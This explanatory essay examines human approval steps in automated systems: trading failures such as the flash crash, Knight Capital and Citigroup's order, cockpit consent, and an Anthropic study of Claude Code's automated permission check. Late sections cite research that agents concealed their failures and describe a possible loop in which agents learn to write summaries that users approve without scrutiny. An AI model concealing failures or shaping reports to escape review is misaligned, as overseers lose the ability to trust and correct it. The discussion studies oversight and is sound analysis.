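Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, measured how Hybrid affected the market. The exchange moved stocks to Hybrid in groups over a few months, which helped them separate its effects from those of general market conditions. As execution time fell from ten seconds to less than one, the bid-ask spread widened. The spread is the gap between the prices at which a trader can immediately buy and sell, so trading in a hurry became more expensive.

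They attribute the wider spread to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. A specialist who completes each trade himself can hold back when he suspects that news is breaking. If software completes trades automatically, a better-informed trader can trade at the specialist's displayed price before the specialist changes it, so the specialist protects himself by quoting worse prices to everyone.

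Prices also became less noisy, meaning that fewer small movements were unrelated to a company's value. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, an earlier paper on the same change, reported instead that short-lived price swings had increased. These results are hard to reconcile, but both papers found that trading became faster and more expensive. The earlier paper also found less cooperation on the floor, where traders had reason to treat each other well because they dealt with one another every day.

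Automating the publication of quotes had the opposite effect on costs. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott and two co-authors studied the 2003 change in which software took over this task from specialists. Spreads narrowed for large stocks, and adverse selection fell. Publishing a quote mostly involves copying a number, so a person adds little but delay, whereas completing a trade sometimes requires judging whether the price is still right.

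Hybrid still left room for that judgement. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic execution stopped and the exchange went back to an auction run by people, an arrangement that resembled a soft block. Hendershott and Moulton report that automatic execution was available 98.9 per cent of the time immediately after the change.

The people who remained on the floor may still have been useful. When the NYSE closed its trading floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19, trading continued electronically, but the economists Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch found that spreads and pricing errors increased.

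### What a few microseconds are worth

In many markets, the first firm to react to public news takes the whole profit. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in an index fund in New York, and the price of futures on the same index jumps in Chicago. Everyone can see that the New York offer is now too cheap. The firm sends a message to cancel it, while its rivals send orders to buy. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the fastest rival buys the shares at the old price unless the cancellation arrives first.

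Budish, Cramton and Shim described this race in 2015. They found that the typical opportunity to profit from such a gap between futures and fund prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 by 2011, but each was still worth about as much. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Firms had to keep spending on speed to win the same money and, as in the brokers' game, none could safely stop.

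Ordinary market data record only the winners, so the size of the whole race was unknown. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. These included failed attempts to buy or cancel, which showed who had lost and by how much.

A typical large British stock had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in the hundred largest stocks, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later.

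Extrapolating from nine weeks of data in one country, Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The volume figure depends on what counts as a race. If the time window is widened to as much as three milliseconds, races' share of volume rises to 44 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that an exchange design without these races, such as one that matches orders in batches, would cut investors' cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent.

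A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, roughly 20,000 times the gap between the winner and loser of a typical race. A firm that needed a person's approval before cancelling an outdated offer would therefore lose every race. The broker in the earlier model lost £0.30 per order to a faster rival, but the slower firm here loses the whole trade, so no realistic catch rate could justify asking for approval.

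Speed matters much less to an ordinary investor. Race profits amount to 0.0042 per cent of trading volume, or 42p on a £10,000 purchase. If she takes thirty seconds to think before buying, the price is about as likely to move in her favour as against her, unless she is reacting to news. This helps explain why people still approve so many investment decisions but rarely approve the small orders that software sends to carry them out.

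### Brokers who let clients skip the check

Only a broker that belongs to an exchange can send orders to it. The broker's customers normally send their orders through its systems, which check that a customer has enough money and has not typed an absurd price or quantity. These checks take time, and by the 2000s even microseconds of delay mattered to some customers.

Some brokers therefore lent these clients their exchange identification code and let them send orders directly, without the broker seeing the orders first. The industry called this "naked" access. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that it accounted for 38 per cent of US share trading, though I know of no official count. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, compared the practice to lending a car to a friend who has no licence.

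Most of the checks that these clients avoided were already automated, so competition can remove automated checks as well as human ones if the delay drives away enough business. If a client's software malfunctioned, other firms could also lose money. The broker had to pay for trades the client could not afford, and if the broker failed too, its trading partners bore the remaining losses.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Every broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that do the following before an order enters the market:

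1. They stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, beyond a credit or capital limit set in advance.
2. They stop orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, or that look like duplicates.
3. They stop orders that break other regulations.

The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The market access rule covers the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. It restored the check but not human approval of each order, since a person sets the limits and software applies them. Like Europe's two-pilot rule, it applies to every competitor, although brokers still compete to make the check faster.

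### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, six months before the SEC adopted that rule, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The figures below come from an edited version of its summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

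At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

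By 2:45 there were almost no buyers left. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell 1.7 per cent over about the same period. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

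Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had software that stopped automatically after a large price move so that a person could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market. Some traded by hand, but could follow only a few stocks while volume rose almost tenfold. With so few firms left in the market, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below earlier ones.

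Human approval could probably have helped with the original sale. The same group had earlier made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, while the whole sale in May took twenty minutes. If a trader had released the May contracts a thousand at a time, she would have approved about 35 batches in the first thirteen minutes, or one every 22 seconds, and could have stopped when she saw the price collapse. But a price limit in the algorithm would have done the same without her attention.

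How much that would have changed is disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the sale made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in the contract and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The fund's order was therefore one of several pressures on a weak market.

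The high-frequency trades happened too fast for anyone to approve them individually. When people at other firms did have time to think, their caution left the market with fewer buyers. Each decision may have been sensible for the firm that made it, but together these decisions made the second stage of the crash worse.

The NYSE's human fallback gave mixed results. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) studies how the exchange automated between 2003 and 2012 and argues that its combination of people and software was more resilient in the crash. Schapiro, quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment*, thought that differences between the exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse. When the NYSE slowed trading in a stock so that people could step in, Regulation NMS no longer protected the NYSE's prices, and other exchanges could keep trading the stock without it. Both views can be right, because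 a pause may steady trading on one exchange while pushing orders to others that have no buyers.

Sellers could not avoid the futures pause by selling the same contract on another exchange, because the E-Mini traded only in Chicago.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. The market access rule had been in force for a year by then. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure that began years earlier, an account Knight neither admitted nor denied.

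Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had its own counter that determined when it stopped. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight's technicians installed new code for an NYSE programme and reused the signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. They updated only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned its order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before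 the market opened at 9:30.

At 9:30 the eighth server began to fill customers' orders with no working counter. From 212 orders it produced about four million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. While looking for the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

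A second person's approval before the new code went live could have prevented the loss, because a simple comparison of the servers would have revealed the one the technician missed. A hard block tied to the $2 million limit, or a check that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it, could have contained the loss. Having a person approve each customer's order would not have helped, because all 212 were genuine, and nobody could have approved each trade at about 1,500 a second.

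Knight had strong reason to prevent the error, because much of the harm fell on the firm itself. The loss brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with a rival the following year. Other traders were affected too, since prices moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks. As with Boeing, the missing check looks more like Rasmussen's drift than a calculation that checks cost too much, because ten minutes of a second technician's time would have cost almost nothing.

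Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Pauses for the whole market

After the flash crash of May 2010, regulators wanted a way to give people time to respond without putting the firm or exchange that stopped first at a disadvantage. A circuit breaker does this by halting every exchange at once. The United States had had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, but the crash was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved new circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halted trading in a stock on every exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five.

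Price bands later replaced these. Software sets a band around a stock's average price over the past five minutes, typically 5 per cent either side for a large company, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Exchanges can therefore prevent a share from selling for a penny instead of cancelling the sale afterwards. Trading across the whole market now stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. If it falls 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. The 7 per cent halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

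A circuit breaker gives people more time to decide, but it is not an approval step, because trading resumes without anyone's consent. The futures pause of 2010 lasted five seconds, which may be enough for an attentive trader to cancel an order but not to find out why prices are falling. It probably helped mostly by letting software and waiting buyers catch up. A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to make telephone calls.

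Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it twice closed the market early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

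### What people still approve

People now give fewer approvals in stock trading, but each one covers more trades. When a fund manager approves the sale of 75,000 contracts, the choice of algorithm to carry out the sale can matter more than the decision to sell.

Deploying new trading software is another such decision. Under European Union rules in force since 2018, someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. A delay at this stage does little harm because the software is not yet trading, whereas one missed fault can affect millions of orders. Knight's technicians could have waited an hour for a colleague to check their work without losing any trades to faster competitors.

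People also set the limits that automated checks apply. Under European rules, a firm may send an order that its checks have blocked only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The safeguard is weaker when a trader can dismiss a warning without anyone else's approval, as Citigroup's mistaken order of 2022 showed.

These broader approvals can also become a formality. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule required. It stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake. All of them believed Knight was following the rule.

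The last decision is when to stop trading. European rules require firms to have a kill switch, which cancels their outstanding orders and blocks new ones. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that brokers should also have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* argues that regulators must re-examine safeguards that depend on human judgement and speed.

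A firm has good reason to hesitate before using a kill switch. Stopping a system that is working properly loses business, and stopping halfway through a set of linked trades may leave the firm holding shares it meant to sell immediately. Knight's staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

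## Why do people approve things they should stop?

Knight's chief executive let mistakes through when he signed his certificate. People do this because most of what they see is harmless, the requests keep coming, they have other work to do, and the system has nearly always been right. After some years, they may also have lost the knowledge they need to spot a mistake.

### One bad order in a thousand

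If the broker's reviewer in the earlier model spent thirty seconds on each order, she would work for more than eight hours, on average, between harmful orders. She learns from experience to approve quickly, because a careless approval almost always turns out fine, while a refusal has to be explained immediately as a customer waits.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, because they had learned to stop searching sooner.

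The approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is checking the orders. If one order in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of orders and a reviewer who never looks approves all of them. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which orders were harmful.

People also watch an automated system less closely when it has a good record. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that people monitor automation badly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts and novices alike, and that simple practice does not prevent it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered a marker and managed fuel tanks while a computer monitored gauges for faults. The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the computer missed when its reliability stayed constant,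 but about four-fifths when its reliability kept rising and falling. They caught nearly all the faults when the gauges were their only task, so the faults were not hard to see.

This complicates the broker's calculation, which treated the error rate and the catch rate as independent. If reviewers become less watchful as software becomes more reliable, the catch rate falls along with the error rate, and the approval step loses value faster than it would if only the error rate fell.

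### Consent in the cockpit

Billings feared that pilots' consent to automated actions would become perfunctory. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots judge the actions they consent to in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents, responding to air traffic control instructions that the aircraft's automation proposed to carry out. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction combined incompatible goals, or it was reasonable but the automation would carry it out inappropriately.

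The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why pilots easily miss things the automation does beyond what they asked. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look for signs that the system is following their instructions instead of scanning all their instruments. In some aircraft, entering a new landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent. A pilot who changes the runway sees that the new one appears and has no reason to check whether the restrictions are still there. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened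 the page that showed evidence of an error still missed it on a cluttered display.

Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' failures to poor feedback from the system and to the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. Telling pilots to concentrate harder would not fix either problem. The experiment may also overstate how well pilots catch conflicts, because in service they meet far fewer than one per descent.

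### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, Bainbridge described a deeper problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. Designers give these decisions to the computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The person checking therefore cannot repeat the calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable. People learn to judge that by doing the work themselves, which they no longer do once the computer takes over.

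Some skills last better than others. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Those three tasks require the kind of judgement an approver depends on.

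Doctors may quickly lose skill at a task when AI helps them with it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so something else that changed over those months may explain the drop. The doctors were also using the AI as an aid, which is not quite the same as approving a machine's actions.

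### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm approved an order thousands of times larger than intended. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

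The trader did check the result. The field that normally showed the order's value had lost its price feed, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, and the trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them. Like the pilots Olson described, the trader looked for a sign that everything was as expected, and found it in the one field that was wrong.

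At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) classes 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because market data was missing. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down.

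The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second window, which displayed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders reached Citigroup's trading system within the same minute. The design of the first window largely explains the first click, but not the second, when the total was on the screen.

| What happened to the order | Amount |
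|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trader confirmed | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during the sale | $163 billion |
| The market bought before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none on. As European share prices fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the order three minutes later.

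Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

Habit probably played a part. The PRA describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020, when a trader closed a similar window and sent an order with the wrong price limits. That trader indicated that the window appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. People who often dismiss a warning without harm have little reason to read the next one, though none of this proves why the trader clicked in 2022.

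The automated checks performed far better than the person did, though their settings had also been neglected. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have stopped the entire order, but Citigroup installed it there only eleven days after the error. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff had also loosened a control that suspends trading in a share after a large price move, raising the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the trigger again until after the incident, which is the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

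### A test with 1,053 paid reviewers

The AI company Anthropic has published the largest test of approval in AI agents described here. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. As originally designed, it asks for permission before taking actions that could do damage. Its auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second AI model that checks each proposed action and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

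According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work. This suggests that people pay more attention to a single large decision than to a stream of small ones. But the difference also reflects what users are judging, because they may reject a safe plan for being a poor way to do the job, and most individual commands are harmless.

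Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

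The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had refused.

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from the check's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about one in twenty of the 116 commands that the check missed, which weakens the common argument that a person should be kept because she notices what the software overlooks.

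The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after fifty or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

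Anthropic sells the product and published these results when announcing that auto mode would become the default for many of its customers, so it had an interest in a large gap. The testers also risked none of their own code. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, but she might also read less carefully after approving thousands of harmless prompts. The test is therefore good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous actions at a very high rate, but much weaker evidence that the rate in ordinary use is 86 per cent.

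Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

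The test also did not measure careful review. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, so a person did catch those mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges in the article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully. It has since strengthened the check, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

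### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond boredom with prompts. A user of an AI agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts. The agent also does the work that would have maintained her skills or taught them to a beginner. This leaves her less able to recognise unusual events than she was before she had the agent.

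Their paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. That research supports parts of the argument well. Many studies have found that people rely too much on automated advice. Research on experienced developers supervising coding agents found that they treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes it less reassuring that users reject 39 per cent of plans, because checking a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it.

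Mitchell and colleagues have only indirect evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. Some of it is developers' own accounts of losing concentration. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model's help, but this does not come close to showing that a programmer can no longer recognise a dangerous command.

Their phrase also covers processes that happen at different speeds. The testers' attention seems to have declined within a single session, and a break might have restored it. A session is far too short for anyone to forget how to read a command. Losing a skill takes months, and recovering it takes practice. A developer who has only worked with agents may have no earlier skill to recover, so neither rest nor refresher exercises would be enough.

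Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because the summary sounds confident. The agent's developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. That version learns to write summaries that people approve quickly, and users then examine its work even less. Each step is plausible, and the paper cites research finding that people preferred AI models that agreed with them and that agents concealed their failures. But it calls the loop "potential" and does not document a product in which every step has happened.

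People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. The effort required does differ, but that does not show that people will fail to adapt. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on how quickly agents are changing.

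### From a weak check to no check

Removing an approval step is easy to justify once someone has measured a low catch rate. The broker's approval step caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, and the harm it prevented did not justify its cost. If an automated check catches 89 per cent, replacing the person saves time and stops more errors. Anthropic reasoned this way, and the comparison is fair for many of its users. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began in a mode that skips permission prompts, so an automated check adds protection for those users.

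But the low catch rate is partly due to the design of the approval step. The company that builds an agent decides how often to interrupt the user. If it interrupts her a hundred times a day, she gets into the habit of clicking "approve", and that habit becomes evidence that she adds nothing. This can happen without anyone planning it. Anthropic compared its check with ordinary prompts, which shows what to do about people who click through them. It did not test the check against a person who sees only a few prompts, each for an action with a good chance of being dangerous.

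An automated check could create those conditions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a check with the error rates Anthropic published for the earlier version of its own would flag about 480 of every 100,000 actions, and roughly one in six of those would be harmful. Someone who reviewed only the flagged actions would have far fewer decisions to make and far more reason to look closely at each. She would never see the harmful actions the check missed, so her review would improve the handling of flagged actions but would not replace the check.

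British regulators treated Citigroup's order as a design failure. They criticised the lack of hard blocks, but the FCA also faulted the warning window itself, stating that well-designed windows let traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order. A redesigned approval step must also control what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes reviews that only record a rejection from those in which a rejection changes what the system can do. The 284 alerts at Citigroup were of the first kind, because the orders went ahead while the alerts were still unread.

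However, a redesigned approval step is meant to make people slow down and think, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI. A firm that improves its approval step may therefore lose customers to one that removes it, even if the improved step would have caught more mistakes.

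## Does competition cause the loss of approval steps?

No study seems to have counted approval steps across an industry before and after competition increased, which would be the direct way to answer this question. Economists have instead compared accidents at more and less profitable airlines, and measured accidents and output after airlines and nuclear plants had to start competing on price. Their results are mixed, and they do not measure approval steps.

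### Airline profits and accidents

Competition tends to reduce profits, so if less profitable airlines have more accidents, competition may be weakening their safeguards. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the year before. Accidents themselves cost money, and using the earlier year's margin helps keep that from distorting the comparison. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general changes over time.

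Airlines with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. However, the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so good management probably isn't the only reason that profitable airlines are safer. The link was clearest at small airlines, and there was no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that the regulator may watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to economise.

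The effect is small compared with the general improvement in airline safety. In one version of Rose's model, accident rates fell by about 7 per cent a year, so a drop of one standard deviation in an airline's margin offset roughly one year of improvement.

Madsen (2013) instead found, in a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, that accidents were most likely at airlines whose financial results were close to their profit targets. According to BYU, his university, an accident became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which results differed from the target in either direction. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously cuts safety spending to reach a figure, which is closer to Vaughan's account of Challenger than to the broker's calculation.

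Rose's results imply that an airline doing very badly should have more accidents, while Madsen's imply that it should have fewer. The results may conflict partly because the two studies measured different things, since an airline can have a thin margin and still be exactly on target. But Rose also compared airlines with their own past, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the conflict. A third study, *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA*, reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but none in tests of those two variables alone.

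Even a firm link between profits and accidents would not show whether competition is to blame. Rose points out that one would also need to know how competition affected profits and whether airlines had previously been spending the right amount on safety.

### After airlines began to compete on price

Until 1978 a federal board set US air fares and decided which airlines could fly where. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from firms that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and granted none, according to the NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), which outside researchers wrote as American nuclear plants were entering competitive markets. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service. When Congress freed fares, people worried that less visible qualities such as safety would suffer, as Rose recounts in *Fear of Flying?*.

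Accident rates kept falling. Rose found no rise in risk after 1978, and the NRC review cites figures in which the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure fell to less than a third of its earlier level in the first six years. That rate later rose by about half but stayed well below the old level. Airlines also ran their engines longer between major overhauls, and the engines shut down in flight no more often than before. Perhaps airlines had been doing more maintenance than they needed to. If so, competition removed a precaution that cost more than it was worth, as it would for the broker whose reviewer caught almost nothing.

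The case of Eastern Air Lines is more worrying. Regulators fined it $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged the company and some of its managers over falsified maintenance records. Eastern admitted some of the charges in 1991. An airliner may not return to service until a qualified person has signed for the work, so a false signature removes that approval step even though the paperwork looks complete. No accident was traced to these violations, so a study of accident rates would have missed them. But Eastern already had weak finances and bitter labour disputes before deregulation in 1978, and one troubled airline cannot show how competition affects other airlines.

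The NRC review also warns that decades of improving technology may have masked harm from deregulation. Accident rates fell after 1978, but they might have fallen faster without deregulation. No group of large American airlines stayed under the old system to provide a comparison.

### After reactors began to sell at market prices

American nuclear plants allow a comparison between reactors that faced competition and reactors that did not. From the late 1990s, utilities in many states sold or transferred their reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at the market price. Almost half of the country's 103 reactors changed hands this way, while the rest stayed with utilities that charged prices set by a state commission.

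Using 40 years of data on individual reactors, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that these changes were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. Karney (2019) later replicated the increase in output in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*. The new owners had good reason to keep their plants running, because a 2,000-megawatt plant earns $120,000 an hour at $60 a megawatt-hour and spends little on fuel. A regulated utility, by contrast, could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers.

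The sales also put many reactors under a few large operators, so the gain may not be due to competition alone. Several of the plants that utilities later sold had long outages in the late 1990s, so part of the gain may also have been recovery from an unusually bad period.

Shorter outages could mean better planning or hurried inspections. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore examined safety at the same plants. She compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at reactors they kept, a method called difference-in-differences. The method works if safety would have changed similarly in both groups without the sales. The two groups had similar safety records before the sales, and the timing of sales depended mostly on state electricity policy. The figures in the table come from the version in her dissertation,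 *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). The second column adjusts for running time, because a reactor that runs longer has more time in which something can go wrong.

| Measure of safety | Change after sale | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

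The figures in the first column are imprecise, and those for unplanned power changes and enforcement actions are compatible with anything from a large fall to a rise of about 6 per cent. The figures in the second column are firmer, especially for unplanned power changes. Hausman also checked whether the new owners were hiding problems. She found fewer violations for withholding information from the NRC or punishing employees who raised concerns, but such violations are too rare for the difference to be strong evidence.

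Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for unplanned power changes. After they corrected what they saw as errors in data and method, the improvement was much smaller and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition made these reactors measurably less safe.

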